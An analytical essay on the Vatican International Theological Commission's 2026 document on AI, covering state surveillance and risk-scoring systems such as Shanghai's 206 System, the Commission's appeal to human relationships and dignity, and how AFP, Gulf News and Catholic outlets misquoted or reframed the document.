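A government without China's network of officials may gain more from AI than China does. Carrozza and colleagues argue that such a government can now buy a complete surveillance system that it could never have built, and that the greatest danger may lie in countries that are only partly authoritarian. They do not measure this, but Beraja and colleagues provide some indirect support with their finding that Chinese companies that won police contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

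Democracies use the technology too. During recent youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police sent vans with cameras and facial recognition to scan the crowds and check faces against their databases, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*. Activists have challenged this in court, which would be much harder for protesters in China. The use of the vans does not show that they kept anyone from protesting.

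Worldwide figures show a decline in freedom online but give little evidence of AI's part in it. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) rates countries on 21 indicators, and the one that has worsened most consistently over 15 years is manipulation of online information by governments and other powerful groups. Their methods include AI-generated content, paid commenters, imitation news sites and influencers who hide their links to the government. AI cannot have started the trend, because language models could not write convincing propaganda for most of that period.

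Freedom House's next report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), describes many kinds of government putting up new barriers online. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, write that the report records a sixteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom, and that only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries it considers free. One of the most serious events was in Iran, where the government imposed the longest national internet shutdown Freedom House has ever recorded, though a shutdown does not require AI.

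### Risk scores in Shanghai's criminal cases

The Commission has doubts about automated decisions, including those in criminal cases and the assessment of prisoners (para. 40). One of the better-documented systems of this kind is Shanghai's "206 System", launched in 2019 to combine data from the police, prosecutors and courts. The company iFlyTek developed it. According to Ryan and colleagues, the system checks evidence, which could make trials fairer, but it also assesses how dangerous a suspect is. Prosecutors and judges can use the assessment when deciding whether to arrest someone or suspend a sentence.

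Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that recommendations on matters such as detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables. Some were plainly relevant, such as the seriousness of the alleged crime, but others included the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. A poor person could therefore be more likely to await trial in a cell than a rich person accused of the same crime. The system also learned from past cases, so it may repeat any prejudice in earlier decisions, for example against Uyghurs.

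Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell how often it is wrong. The Commission worries about this kind of obscurity.

An example shows why a defendant would need those figures. Suppose a system assesses 10,000 suspects, of whom 500 would commit another crime if released. It labels 90 per cent of these 500 as dangerous, along with 10 per cent of the other 9,500. Of the 1,400 people it labels dangerous, 950, or about two thirds, would not commit another crime. A prosecutor who knew only that the system was "90 per cent accurate" would probably trust it far too much.

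Chinese defendants have little chance to correct such mistakes. Courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and the conviction rate was 99.7 per cent. Errors have had direct consequences in Xinjiang, where the state closely watches the Uyghur population. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously looks for supposed signs of instability. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow the system without question.

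Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll-call that flagged prisoners who appeared angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. A prisoner who knows this has a reason to control his expression as well as his conduct. This is a literal form of social control, although nobody has published evidence of how prisoners responded.

Courts outside China also use AI. Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs, and two Malaysian states have used AI to recommend sentences since 2020. In the United States, researchers found serious racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. Ryan and colleagues believe no other country has gone as far as China, but they think AI has worsened existing dangers in China's justice system and has not clearly created new ones.

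AI also puts pressure on the officials who use it. Shanghai's prosecutors have a newer system, based on language models, that recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why, fill in a form and send it to a superior. Prosecutors can still disagree, but agreeing is faster and less risky. Over the years, this pressure could affect many more cases than the occasional dramatic error.

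## Why does the document answer with human relationships and dignity?

The International Theological Commission answers the dangers of AI mainly with an account of what a human being is, and offers few practical measures. It holds that people need "a saving relationship" rather than an evolutionary leap beyond their present condition (para. 128). Piro's *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity’s future lies in relationship, not technology* summarizes this position in its title, although the Commission does not ask anyone to choose between relationships and technology.

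The Commission developed this answer mainly to counter transhumanism and posthumanism. It never explains how close relationships, or a belief in human dignity, would protect anyone from having their behaviour analysed and shaped as described in paragraph 39. Readers have to infer the connection from remarks scattered across the second and third chapters.

### Identity as something people receive

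The Commission begins its argument with birth. Nobody chooses to exist, and a baby is "preceded and welcomed by the desire of others" (para. 86). Parents give it a name and a language, and it learns to trust and to reason because somebody looks after it. The Commission concludes that "dependence on love is the condition of autonomy" (para. 88), which contradicts the common view that people become free by needing others less. This is also why it complains that transhumanists forget that everyone is first of all somebody's child.

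Although people receive an identity, nobody enters life "already fully defined and perfect", and people have to learn who they are both as children and as adults (para. 112). They change by marrying, moving abroad, learning a language or taking up new customs (para. 113). The Commission compares forming an identity to sewing a suit to one's own measurements instead of putting on a ready-made uniform (para. 116). The suit still has to be made from cloth, which in this comparison is what a person has received from nature, family and culture.

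The Commission comes closest to connecting all this with digital life when it discusses recognition. It says in paragraph 110 that people come to accept themselves when others want and love them, and that they need this recognition just as much as the kind they often look for online. Together with its earlier remarks on the search for approval (para. 43), this suggests that people who feel wanted and loved enough will be less desperate for recognition online.

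José Ramón Amor Pan, who coordinates a bioethics observatory at the Fundación Pablo VI in Spain, was disappointed by the chapter on identity, which he found the least interesting of the four but thought could have been the most valuable. One weakness is that the Commission describes the child as "welcomed and surrounded by parental care" (para. 88), which is not true of every child. It concedes that psychological, relational and cultural factors can make it hard for people to perceive that they are loved (para. 110), but says little about what those people should do.

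### Belonging to a people

Beyond the family, the Commission values belonging to a people and a tradition. It calls these ways of belonging "almost a barrier" to a uniform globalisation that does not always help people to form real bonds (para. 85). It sees a threat in a global culture where the leisure industry increasingly determines how people dress, eat, celebrate and relax (para. 78). People whose town has its own festival, recipes and songs can compare these with whatever a streaming service recommends, so they have more reason to refuse it than people whose town has none.

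The Commission describes a people as a group that has formed over time in a particular territory and shares a culture, meaning values, practices and habits by which its members recognise one another (para. 90). It thinks nobody has an identity without belonging to a people, though a person may belong critically. It says friendships across a society start from shared parts of life such as home, work and celebrations, rather than from abstract ideas (para. 91).

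The Commission also expects people to look beyond their own group. It says that people become themselves through others, provided they do not live these relationships in a "selfish and closed manner" (para. 119). Quoting the Second Vatican Council, it adds that people fully find themselves only through "a sincere gift of themselves" (para. 120). Authentic identity also requires contact with those who are really different. People should listen to others to understand why they are different, and acknowledge their right to be different (para. 121).

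A people in the Commission's sense and the online "tribes" it criticises in paragraph 45 both give their members recognition. The main difference is that members of a tribe earn it by agreeing, and treat outsiders as enemies. A people at its best can argue with outsiders and learn from them, though many actual peoples behave more like tribes.

### How close ties might protect someone

The idea that relationships protect people is therefore an inference from the text, though a fairly natural one. If Giulia, the student in the earlier example, had close friends in her new city, she would have less need to trust strangers about the hospital. And if those friends liked her whatever she posted, the 400 likes for her angry message would matter less to her.

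Close relationships could also help Paolo, the borrower in the loan example. His sister might read the contract with him, or lend him the rent so he can take a week to compare offers. The bank's prediction depends on his being worried and short of time, and her help can change both. She also knows things about him that don't appear in his card payments, such as why he moved house twice last year.

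However, these ties can also make people easier to manipulate. People often believe a false story because a cousin forwarded it, and a fraudster who imitates a son's voice relies on his mother's love. The claim that bonds protect people is plausible but untested. The Commission cites no study comparing how easily people with strong and weak ties change their minds. Researchers could run one, for instance by measuring people's loneliness before they talk to a persuasive chatbot.

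Relationships protect people much less from control than from manipulation. A loving family does not stop a camera from recognising a protester, and a prisoner with devoted parents still has to satisfy the system that scores his conduct. The Commission's idea of dignity is more useful in such cases because it gives a reason to object to the system itself.

### Dignity as a gift

According to the Commission, people's "infinite dignity" is a free gift that precedes anything they do, not something they build or acquire (para. 2). The Commission says that God has loved and willed each person, so each has a worth that nobody has to claim or deserve (para. 109). In a footnote to paragraph 107, it adds that people who cannot exercise the usual human abilities keep their full dignity. It applies the same idea to disability in paragraph 118, which Amor Pan singles out for praise.

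Relationships alone cannot explain why everyone has equal dignity. If people had worth only because others loved them, an orphan nobody welcomed would have less worth than a child with doting parents. The Commission rules this out by teaching that God loves first, so nobody should feel "superfluous" (para. 101). Relationships help people discover their worth and live by it, but do not create it.

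In paragraph 100, the Commission says that nobody may subject human beings to "any exclusively political, economic or social measure" that diminishes their dignity. "Measure" can mean a policy or a yardstick, and so can *medida*, the word in the Spanish text that Amor Pan quotes. If it means a policy, the sentence forbids governments and companies to take certain actions. If it means a yardstick, the sentence forbids them to judge a person's worth by usefulness, income or obedience alone. The word "exclusively" fits the yardstick reading slightly better, and that reading is more relevant to scores and profiles.

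Neither reading forbids scores altogether. A bank that estimates whether Paolo can repay €10,000 is measuring him economically, but it need not treat the result as a judgment of his worth. The sentence does condemn a system in which everyone from landlords to police treats a person according to one number, even if that number is accurate. In the earlier example of a system that labels 1,400 suspects dangerous, 450 would commit another crime, and they have the same dignity as the 950 who were wrongly labeled.

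### Why human action is not material

The Commission makes the claims needed to argue against treating human action as "material" (para. 39), but it doesn't combine them into an argument. It says that nobody can legitimately reduce a person to an object (para. 125) and, quoting John Paul II, that nobody may subordinate a person "as a mere means or instrument" to the species or to society (para. 135). It also says that people express in their actions who they are and who they want to be (para. 116). If so, a person's actions are not raw material for others to use. Anyone who secretly shapes them takes over part of that person's task of becoming who they are, which the Commission believes God has entrusted to each person's freedom (para. 111).

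In *Tecnologia, social, IA*, the Italian writer Tommaso Scandroglio (2026) describes this danger as an exchange of roles, in which the human being may become the object acted upon and the tool the subject that acts. He applies this to identity, warning that social media, AI and countless devices could end up forming people's sense of who they are. He compares the user who lives by likes and followers to Narcissus, who exists only as a reflection in the water.

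The argument depends heavily on the word "mere". A passenger does nothing wrong by treating a bus driver as a means of getting to work, because the driver has agreed to drive, knows what the passenger wants and can resign. Paolo has agreed to borrow money, but not to a forecast of how desperate he is. Under the Commission's view of the person, the countdown clock and the hidden cheaper loan are therefore quite clearly wrong. It is less clear whether a high price that the bank states openly is also wrong. The same view allows a doctor to analyse a patient's habits, at the patient's request, to help them give up smoking.

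### What "integral" means

The Commission follows Paul VI in defining integral development as the development of every person and of the whole person (para. 26). Progress for some that leaves others worse off therefore does not count. The Council described the whole person as "body and soul, heart and conscience, mind and will" (para. 7). Since the Commission thinks people become themselves in relation to others, it also includes their communities in the development of the whole person.

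M. Carbajo-Núñez, writing on the blog of the Alphonsian Academy, divides this into three dimensions: material wealth, which economists usually measure by gross domestic product; the degree of cooperation and solidarity between social groups; and a spiritual dimension that includes quality of life and happiness. He writes that growth in material wealth is of little use if quality of life declines and inequality increases.

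By this standard, a city that used AI to cut unemployment by two percentage points would not necessarily have developed. It would also matter whether the new jobs left people time for their families, whether the gains reached the poorest districts, and whether residents were under more surveillance and had become less trusting. The Commission gives no way to weigh these dimensions against each other. If unemployment falls but trust declines, two people who both accept integral development could still disagree about whether to keep the system.

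The idea also gives a reason to distrust data profiles. A profile can record where Paolo goes and what he buys, which covers part of his material life and some of his contacts, but it can't easily record his conscience or his reasons for helping a friend who will never return the favor. A bank that treats the profile as the whole man makes a factual error as well as a moral one.

### The practical proposals

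The Commission makes a handful of practical proposals, mostly in a sentence or two each.

| Paragraph | Who should act | What the Commission asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Society, and by implication governments | Social and economic conditions that let every family welcome and bring up children |
| 94 | States and international bodies | International institutions with enough authority and fairness to reconcile the good of each people with the good of humanity |
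| 95 | Financial institutions | Attention to the real economy, human dignity and the most fragile societies, ahead of the logic of profit |
| 158 | People in business, universities, the arts, culture and politics | Work with theologians on new ways of thinking and acting, especially in education and culture |
| 164 | Christians | Watchfulness for the effects of new technology on the poor, public protest and generous help |

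The proposal on families is partly about priorities. The Commission wants people who hope to enhance humanity to spend less effort planning a being that has outgrown childhood and more effort helping actual parents and children (para. 89). Earlier, it criticizes transhumanism for diverting resources from people who are suffering now (para. 63). For example, a donor with €10 million could support research into living to 150 or help several hundred young couples with their rent. The Commission appreciates medical research, but it would probably ask this donor to think of the couples first.

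The proposal on international institutions is the most relevant to powerful technology companies. The Commission argues that no people can protect its common good through local politics alone, and that the Covid-19 pandemic showed how much countries depend on each other (para. 94). The same reasoning applies to AI, since a small country has little power over a platform whose owners and servers are elsewhere. But the Commission's examples of what these institutions should protect are land, water and air, and it does not mention data or computing power. It also asks who is qualified to decide on the common good, but does not answer (para. 95).

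The Commission ends the document with a paragraph on the poor (para. 164). It says that technological development "favours above all those who already have much power", and that its risks will be greatest for people who are of no use to the powerful, who could become "collateral damage". This is close to the premise missing from the argument in paragraph 39, that a few people gain most of the ability to shape others' behaviour. But the Commission asserts it without explaining it, 125 paragraphs after the warning it would support. Amor Pan finds the whole conclusion redundant and says that this paragraph and the one before it, on Mary, look shoehorned in. His criticism of the paragraph on the poor seems right about its placement, though not about its content.

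The proposals include no rules for the people who build and sell AI. The Commission does not ask for a law requiring companies to disclose their algorithms to public authorities. Although it has doubts about automated decisions (para. 40), it proposes no right of appeal, independent audits or ban. *Antiqua et nova*, an earlier Vatican text, was more direct about who is responsible. Its paragraph 43 addresses "developers, owners, operators, and regulators of AI" as well as users (quoted by the blogger tedp in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*).

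Sympathetic readers have begun to fill the gap. Carbajo-Núñez calls for an "entrepreneurial conscience", in which business owners combine innovation with social responsibility and care for the environment. Leo XIV made policy proposals in *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (Su, 2026), he starts from much the same view of human beings, that they are embodied and relational and have a conscience.

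### Restraining the powerful

A critic could object that this remedy depends on the wrong people changing. Even if Paolo strengthens his friendships and believes in his own dignity, the bank will still offer him the loan at 14 per cent. If his sister helps him refuse, the bank will make the same offer to someone who has no one to help them. The Chinese police officers who buy facial-recognition systems do not need the consent of the families they watch. Depending on strong communities may even burden the people with the least time and money to build them.

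The Commission offers a partial answer by quoting the 2024 Vatican declaration *Dignitas infinita*, which says that freedom needs "specific conditions of an economic, social, juridical, political and cultural order" (para. 111). The word "juridical" means that law is part of the remedy, so someone who accepts this has good reason to support a law against exploitative lending. The Commission leaves such laws to others, which is defensible for a group of theologians whose stated purpose was "a theological and pastoral proposal" (para. 18).

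Despite his complaints, Amor Pan calls the text a significant contribution to the debate about how to govern the present change of era, and says people should not leave such matters to those with powerful economic interests. He finds the Commission's criticism of the globalised economy (para. 71) "very brave".

Still, legislators need more than a reason for a law to decide what to put in it. Two governments could both affirm infinite dignity, and one could ban police facial recognition while the other allowed it with a judge's permission. The Commission's principles exclude some positions, such as the view that people who bring in no profit do not matter, but they do not settle the choice among the options most legislators discuss.

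### Families and peoples that control their members

Families and peoples can be controlling too. Parents read their children's messages, villages punish people who marry outsiders, and nationalist politicians appeal to belonging to silence critics. A daughter whose relatives track her through her phone may find more freedom among strangers online than at home.

The Commission sees much of this danger. It notes that people often define what is theirs by excluding others, and that globalisation can make them see a stranger as an invader (paras 80–81). It says that populists disfigure the word "people" (para. 71), and it warns against uniting a people only by ethnicity, language or the defence of a closed territory, and against dissolving it into an anonymous global culture (para. 92). It wants boundaries to become "thresholds" where people meet (para. 83). It also criticises Christians who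 use social networks to stir up controversy and destroy reputations (para. 48).

Most of these warnings are about how a group treats outsiders. The Commission says less about how a group treats its own members, which is the daughter's problem. It does say that identity can't be reduced to other people's expectations or to fixed social roles (para. 116), and that a community must balance its claims with individual rights (para. 137). Quoting Benedict XVI, it rejects any community that absorbs the individual, as totalitarian states do (para. 155). It also retells Genesis, in which the first killing is between brothers (para. 142), so it does not assume that families are always safe.

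These passages suggest that a bond deserves the Commission's praise if it leaves people freer to become themselves, to disagree and to form ties elsewhere. The daughter's relatives fail this test. However, the Commission does not state the test in this form, and it gives no advice to someone whose family or religious group fails it.

Some readers will see the Commission's own teaching on sex as an example of the problem. It says that accepting one's body as sexed is a gift (para. 117) and that being a man or a woman is not something to manage "according to subjective perception" (para. 136). A transgender person could reply that this is exactly the kind of ready-made uniform the Commission tells people not to wear (para. 116). The Commission would answer that the body comes from God, not from social expectation, so it is part of what a person receives rather than chooses. The formula "a gift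 and a task" does not settle this disagreement over which parts of an identity are received and which are open to choice.

### Readers who do not share the faith

The remedy also rests on beliefs that many people reject. The Commission derives dignity from God's creative love and holds that human beings reach fulfilment only by sharing in God's life through Christ. It still wants to present its understanding of human beings "to everyone" (para. 161).

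Parts of the document's answer do not depend on religious faith. Anyone can observe that children depend on others before they can choose, and that lonely people look for approval. Immanuel Kant gave a secular defence of the ban on treating people as mere means, based on their capacity for reason. The Commission also quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that people should act so that "an authentically human life" can continue on earth, and calls it an inheritance of humanism (para. 58).

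Non-believers lose the Commission's guarantee that everyone has equal dignity and nobody can revoke it, because that guarantee holds only if God exists and loves people as the Commission believes. If dignity depends on reason, someone has to explain why a newborn or a person with severe dementia has as much of it as a professor. If it depends on a society's agreement, the society could withdraw it. Non-believers may still prefer a less secure foundation that they think is real. They can also join the Commission in opposing a particular system without first settling why people matter.

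Christians disagree about the foundation as well. In Patheos' *The Heresies of Today's Technology*, Gene Veith writes that Protestants too can find the Catholic work on AI useful. The Center for Christogenesis, however, criticises *Antiqua et nova* for its medieval understanding of the human. Following the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Center describes the person as "an unfinished phenomenon of evolution". The same objection would partly apply to "Quo vadis, humanitas?", where the Commission maintains that humans have a specific form and an immortal soul (para. 62). But the Commission also says that human nature is not "fixed and static" (footnote to para. 11) and that identity is never complete in this life.

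Scandroglio would like a firmer line. He considers human nature a limit that nobody can cross, and thinks "divinisation", the Commission's word for sharing in God's life, is not quite the right term. He also calls the text wordy and often off its subject. First Things' *AI and the Miracle that Makes Us Human* describes it as "more turgid" than *Antiqua et nova* but "too rich to ignore". The Catholic news site The Pillar, in its *brief guide for busy readers*, finds the style unusually clear for a Vatican document, though it puts the length at around 28,000 words and expects the readers to be mostly theologians, philosophers and lay people who have studied theology. If it is right about the readers, Giulia and Paolo will not hear of the remedy unless teachers, priests, artists or politicians take up the invitation in paragraph 158 and put the remedy into a form the two can use.

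## How accurately did news outlets report the warnings?

Most people who have heard of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" probably know it from a news report about AI and "social control". Many of those reports seem to be based on one article, which the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent out from Vatican City on 4 March 2026, the day the International Theological Commission published the document. AFP quoted the Commission fairly accurately, but its headline changed the main claim. Some journalists who wrote their own versions made more serious mistakes.

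### One article in many outlets

GMA News in the Philippines published the whole AFP article under the headline *Vatican warns AI could lead to 'social control'*. The Star in Malaysia published the same article and headline, with British spelling even inside the quotations. ABS-CBN, another Philippine broadcaster, also used the headline.

French-language outlets also reported the story. The OECD's *Vatican Warns of AI Risks* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, lists articles published on 4 or 5 March by Le Figaro, BFMTV, Le Parisien and CNEWS in France, Le Matin in Switzerland and L'essentiel in Luxembourg. Four of the six headlines put both "contrôle social" and "manipulation" in quotation marks, as AFP's first sentence does in English, so these outlets probably used AFP too.

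The stories published in Manila, Kuala Lumpur and Paris, which all presented the same warning as central, probably relied on AFP's reading of the document. The number of headlines is therefore poor evidence of how important the warning is in the document.

### AFP's quotations

AFP took its quotations from four of the 164 paragraphs. They can now be compared with the official English text, which appeared later.

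| Paragraph | AFP | Official English text | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "dynamics that risk becoming uncontrollable" | "dynamics, which risk becoming uncontrollable" | Slight: AFP's version could mean only some of them |
| 39 | "power or market goals" | "power or market objectives" | None |
| 39 | "Social control increases, as does the risk of manipulation" | "Social control and the risk of manipulation increase" | None |
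| 68 | "Today we are witnessing a loss of the sense of history" | "Today, there is a loss of the sense of history" | None |
| 85 | "a barrier against the spread of a homogenizing globalization" | "almost a barrier to the spread of a uniform globalisation" | AFP's claim is stronger |
| 159 | "never before imagined risks" | "risks never before imagined" | None |

AFP also shortened a sentence from paragraph 68, marking the cut with an ellipsis. The omitted words refer to dissolving the "anamnestic culture" of history, meaning a culture of remembrance. Few newspaper readers would have understood the phrase, and the rest of the sentence makes the same point.

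The missing "almost" matters a little more, because AFP says without qualification that relationships, "particularly within families", hold back a uniform global culture. AFP also presents relationships as an answer to what it calls "the dehumanizing effects of digital technology". The Commission uses the word "dehumanising" in paragraph 128 to describe the project of transhumanism and posthumanism.

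AFP never mentions either movement, although the Commission calls its engagement with them "the focus of the document" in the heading above paragraph 13. This omission probably misled readers more than any of the wording in the table. Anyone who knew the document only from AFP would think it was a report on AI with some remarks about families.

AFP also attributes the warning to "the Vatican" in its headline and first sentence. In the second sentence, it slightly misnames the Commission as the "International Theology Commission", and it never explains that the Commission only advises. Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* explains this in half a sentence.

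### "Could lead to" and "increase"

The Commission writes that social control is increasing, but the headline's "could lead to" turns this statement about the present into a forecast.

The change makes the Commission sound more cautious than it is and makes its claim harder to test. Researchers can test whether social control is already increasing, for example by studying protests in cities where the police have bought facial recognition, but they cannot yet refute a claim that it could increase at some unspecified time.

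The headline applies "could" to social control, which the Commission states without qualification. It leaves out the other half of the Commission's sentence, on manipulation, where "could" would have fit better because the Commission says only that the risk is growing. CNEWS kept the present tense in its French headline but wrote that the *risk* of manipulation and social control is increasing, which also softens the claim about control.

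AFP printed an accurate version of the Commission's sentence in the sixth paragraph of its article, but many people read only headlines and would have missed it.

### Gulf News

Gajitos wrote a longer version, *AI could enable 'social control', warns Vatican*, for Gulf News in Dubai. Some of it is accurate, such as the summary of the Commission's view that digital technology structures people's activities and relationships. But three of the article's eleven quoted phrases refer to something different in the document, and another does not appear in the official English text.

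According to the first sentence, the Commission urges people to strengthen relationships to counter the "tragic consequence" of the artificial world. The phrase comes from paragraph 34, which is about the natural environment. There the "artificial world" consists of things like plastic, steel and concrete, and the Commission complains that people who seek maximum profit exploit the earth without limit, for example by clearing forests for intensive farming, which eventually impoverishes the land. Most readers of the first sentence will think the "artificial world" means a world full of AI.

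The "tragic consequence" is an "ecological debt", especially between the North and the South. According to a footnote, these are mainly social and economic categories rather than geographic ones. Stronger families would do little for a deforested region, and the Commission does not propose them as the remedy.

Gajitos next writes that technologies risk becoming "uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable", but in paragraph 39 these words describe economic, political, social and military dynamics. The Commission does call some technological systems "ungovernable" in paragraph 69, and quoting that paragraph would have supported the sentence.

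The article also describes "tensions or polarities" as a feature of "these times". But in paragraph 130, the Commission uses the phrase for permanent features of human life, such as being both body and spirit, or both an individual and a member of a community.

Gulf News also puts "social control and manipulation" in quotation marks, although the Commission did not write that phrase. Gajitos leaves out the words "the risk of", which removes the difference between the two claims. It then says that advances in AI "could lead to risks" of both, which is even weaker than AFP's headline.

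### Generative AI and AGI

Gajitos presents several of the Commission's claims as being about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or music. The Commission never uses that term. The word "generative" appears in paragraph 136 of its English text, where it describes couples who are open to having children. Gajitos may have got the idea from AFP, which mentions generative AI twice as background.

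Gulf News wrote that generative AI can process data "beyond the control of humans, entities, or states, making it unreliable". This combines two separate points in "Quo vadis, humanitas?", that people cannot always control algorithms (para. 36) and that the data may be unreliable (para. 40). The Commission does not say that a lack of control makes anything unreliable. Even a hospital with complete control of its software could get bad results if a clerk entered the wrong dates of birth.

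In its next sentence, Gulf News warns that the same technology could replace human intelligence. The Commission says only that AGI could replace some aspects of human intelligence, with serious consequences if people give up their own abilities (para. 38). Gulf News omits that condition, so readers cannot tell that the Commission thinks people can do something about those consequences.

Mares's report for the Catholic agency OSV News is much fuller but makes a similar mistake. It quotes the words about replacing aspects of human intelligence as a description of AI in general. It also applies to AI in general a remark from paragraph 41 about developers who proceed without enough caution, which the Commission made about the race to build AGI. The Commission specifically says the distinction between narrow AI and AGI is "useful to clarify" (para. 37), but two quite different outlets left it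 out.

### The sentence about bioengineering laboratories

Gulf News ends its article with a quotation attributed to the document that does not appear in the International Theological Commission's official English text or its 200 footnotes. The quotation, which sounds like the document's main lesson, says that humanity's future will not be settled in "bioengineering laboratories" but depends on how well people deal with the tensions they face now. Mares also attributes this sentence to the document, word for word.

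Both reporters probably copied the sentence from an English source, or one copied it from the other, because two people translating the Italian separately would be unlikely to choose the same 21 English words. AFP's translations, for example, differ from the official ones in nearly every sentence, though they usually mean the same thing.

The most likely source is Piro's summary for Vatican News, the Vatican's news service. Gajitos seems to have used it, because both call digital technology a "true living environment" where the official text has "real", and both refer to the Vatican's vision of the "integral" human being. If the sentence was Piro's own comment, the two reporters mistook a journalist's words for the Commission's.

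This remains unconfirmed. The Middle East Council of Churches republished the opening of Piro's summary, which does not contain the sentence, but a remark about human tensions would fit better in the later part about the fourth chapter. The Commission's Italian text may also have contained the sentence, and the English translator may have left it out. That seems less likely, because the translator would have had to omit a whole, memorable sentence.

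The sentence is a fairly good paraphrase. The Commission thinks people need a "saving relationship" more than an evolutionary leap (para. 128). But it also says that new technologies may bring "real change in the human condition" (para. 159), so it would probably not dismiss the laboratories so easily. Readers who see the quotation marks will assume that nine theologians drafted the sentence and the full Commission voted for it, but a journalist may have written it to end an article.

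### What the Catholic outlets put first

Catholic journalists mostly led with topics other than social control. Mares opened with the danger of replacing the "living God" with a "virtual God". The report also appeared in the National Catholic Reporter, so it reached several outlets, much as AFP's did.

The "virtual God" comes from paragraph 49, at the end of a discussion of religion online. The Commission welcomes the religious information available online, but worries about a "religious market" in which people choose whatever suits them and belong to no community. Its extreme examples include requests for virtual blessings and exorcisms (para. 48). It then says digital religion presents itself as if it could create a God "in its own image and likeness", reversing the biblical account in which God creates human beings in his.

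For example, a grieving man might ask an app every night what God wants from him. If the app learns which answers keep him coming back, it will gradually describe a God who agrees with him. He would also have no priest, congregation or relative to tell him he was wrong. The Commission connects this with transhumanism because in both cases people expect technology to save them.

The first sentence in Mares broadens the warning, so that it seems to be about trust in technology generally. The article later mentions the blessings and exorcisms, and it also covers cosmetic surgery, transhumanism, vocation and the poor, but it doesn't mention social control. Someone who read only AFP and someone who read only OSV News might not have realised they were reading about the same document.

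The National Catholic Register, a separate newspaper from the Reporter, led with the idea that human life is a vocation. This is the most representative lead, because the document has a whole chapter on vocation and returns to it in the conclusion, while social control and the "virtual God" get one paragraph each. However, the Register does not mention social control either. Its leading quotation, that the life of the human being "is vocation", comes from a speech by Pope Francis that the Commission quotes in paragraph 99.

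The Register attributes another of Francis's phrases, about "loneliness, manipulation, exploitation" and violence online, to the Commission (para. 44). Mares does the same with Benedict XVI's remark that the human being is not an atom lost in a random universe (para. 122). These mistakes understate the authority of the words, because popes have more authority than the Commission. AFP correctly attributes its sentence on social control to the Commission.

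Other Catholic outlets chose even broader themes. InfoVaticana began with questions about human identity and destiny, while the Italian agency SIR began with risks to human dignity, identity and social justice. Piro put relationships in the headline.

Piro's summary, published by the Vatican's news service, also misdescribes transhumanism as the desire to improve the living conditions of peoples through science and technology, a definition broad enough to include vaccination. The Commission mentions such a desire in paragraph 9, but as the good side of development, which it contrasts with dreams of replacing humanity. It describes transhumanism in paragraph 14 as seeking to overcome ageing and death and to redesign human beings.

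The summary then places Christian faith between transhumanism and posthumanism, as if it were a moderate position between the two. The Commission rejects both.

### Quoting a document that was not yet in English

The Vatican's bulletin of 4 March contained the International Theological Commission's text in Italian. The National Catholic Register and Zeale reported that the text was at first available only in Italian and that other languages would follow. Mares, writing on 5 March, mentions Italian and Spanish versions. These accounts are compatible if the Spanish version appeared slightly later. The Vatican's website now also has the document in English, French and Portuguese.

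English-speaking journalists therefore had to translate a long theological text themselves, under time pressure, or rely on someone else's translation. This explains most of the small differences in wording, including one within Mares's report, which describes a world "governed by machines" in the headline and "ruled by machines" in the first sentence.

Some differences could affect the meaning. In Mares's version of paragraph 40, the Commission has doubts about automated decisions in "preparing criminal cases in court", while the official English has "prosecuting criminal cases". A system that helps a clerk organize files is much less worrying than one that helps decide whom to prosecute. The National Catholic Register reports that knowledge without a body or a place in the world "can become" a threat to humanity's true good, while the official English says that it "constitutes" one (para.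 41). This softens the warning in the same way as AFP's headline.

The official English text is also imperfect. In paragraph 22 of the Italian, the dream of creating oneself through technology leaves common humanity and the bonds of fraternity "compromessi" (compromised). The official English has "comprises", which is almost certainly a slip for "compromises". So a journalist's translation is not necessarily wrong when it differs from the official one.

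Translation does not excuse the worst mistakes in Gulf News. The "tragic consequence" is an ecological debt, and a reporter who had looked up the sentence in Italian would have seen that it was about land and forests. More likely, Gajitos worked from other people's summaries, which had already taken the quotations out of context. Waiting for the official English would have prevented such mistakes, but by then the story would have been old. Linking to the Italian text and saying who had translated the quotations would have taken little effort.

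### An AI system classifies the story

The OECD's monitor sorts news about AI into categories. An "incident" is a case in which AI has caused harm, a "hazard" is one in which it could plausibly do so, and "complementary information" is background, such as commentary or news of government responses. The monitor classifies the Vatican story as a whole as a hazard that affects the general public, with possible psychological harm and harm to human rights and the public interest.

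It classifies the individual articles less consistently. Those from Le Parisien, CNEWS and Le Matin are listed as hazards, but those from Le Figaro, BFMTV and L'essentiel as complementary information. Le Matin and L'essentiel had nearly the same headline, that AI risks leading to "social control" and "manipulation", and probably carried the same AFP text.

The monitor's summary and its explanation of the hazard label are marked as AI-generated, so an AI system seems to have classified several versions of the same warning about AI inconsistently. The page includes a request that readers not report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

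"Complementary information" is a better label than "hazard". A hazard should be something like a faulty system or a dangerous use of one, and the Commission describes no particular system. If every general warning counted as a hazard, the number of hazards would rise whenever a well-known institution published its opinions, even if AI had not become more dangerous. Anyone who uses the monitor to measure trends in AI risk would need to check how many entries are general warnings.

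The monitor's explanations have the same weakness as AFP's headline, because they refer to "only the possibility" of harm, whereas the Commission says social control is already increasing. The monitor describes "plausible future risks" even for CNEWS, whose headline is in the present tense. It lists "military escalation" among these risks, although the Commission wrote in paragraph 39 only that military dynamics are accelerating.

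## What had the Vatican said before, and what has it said since?

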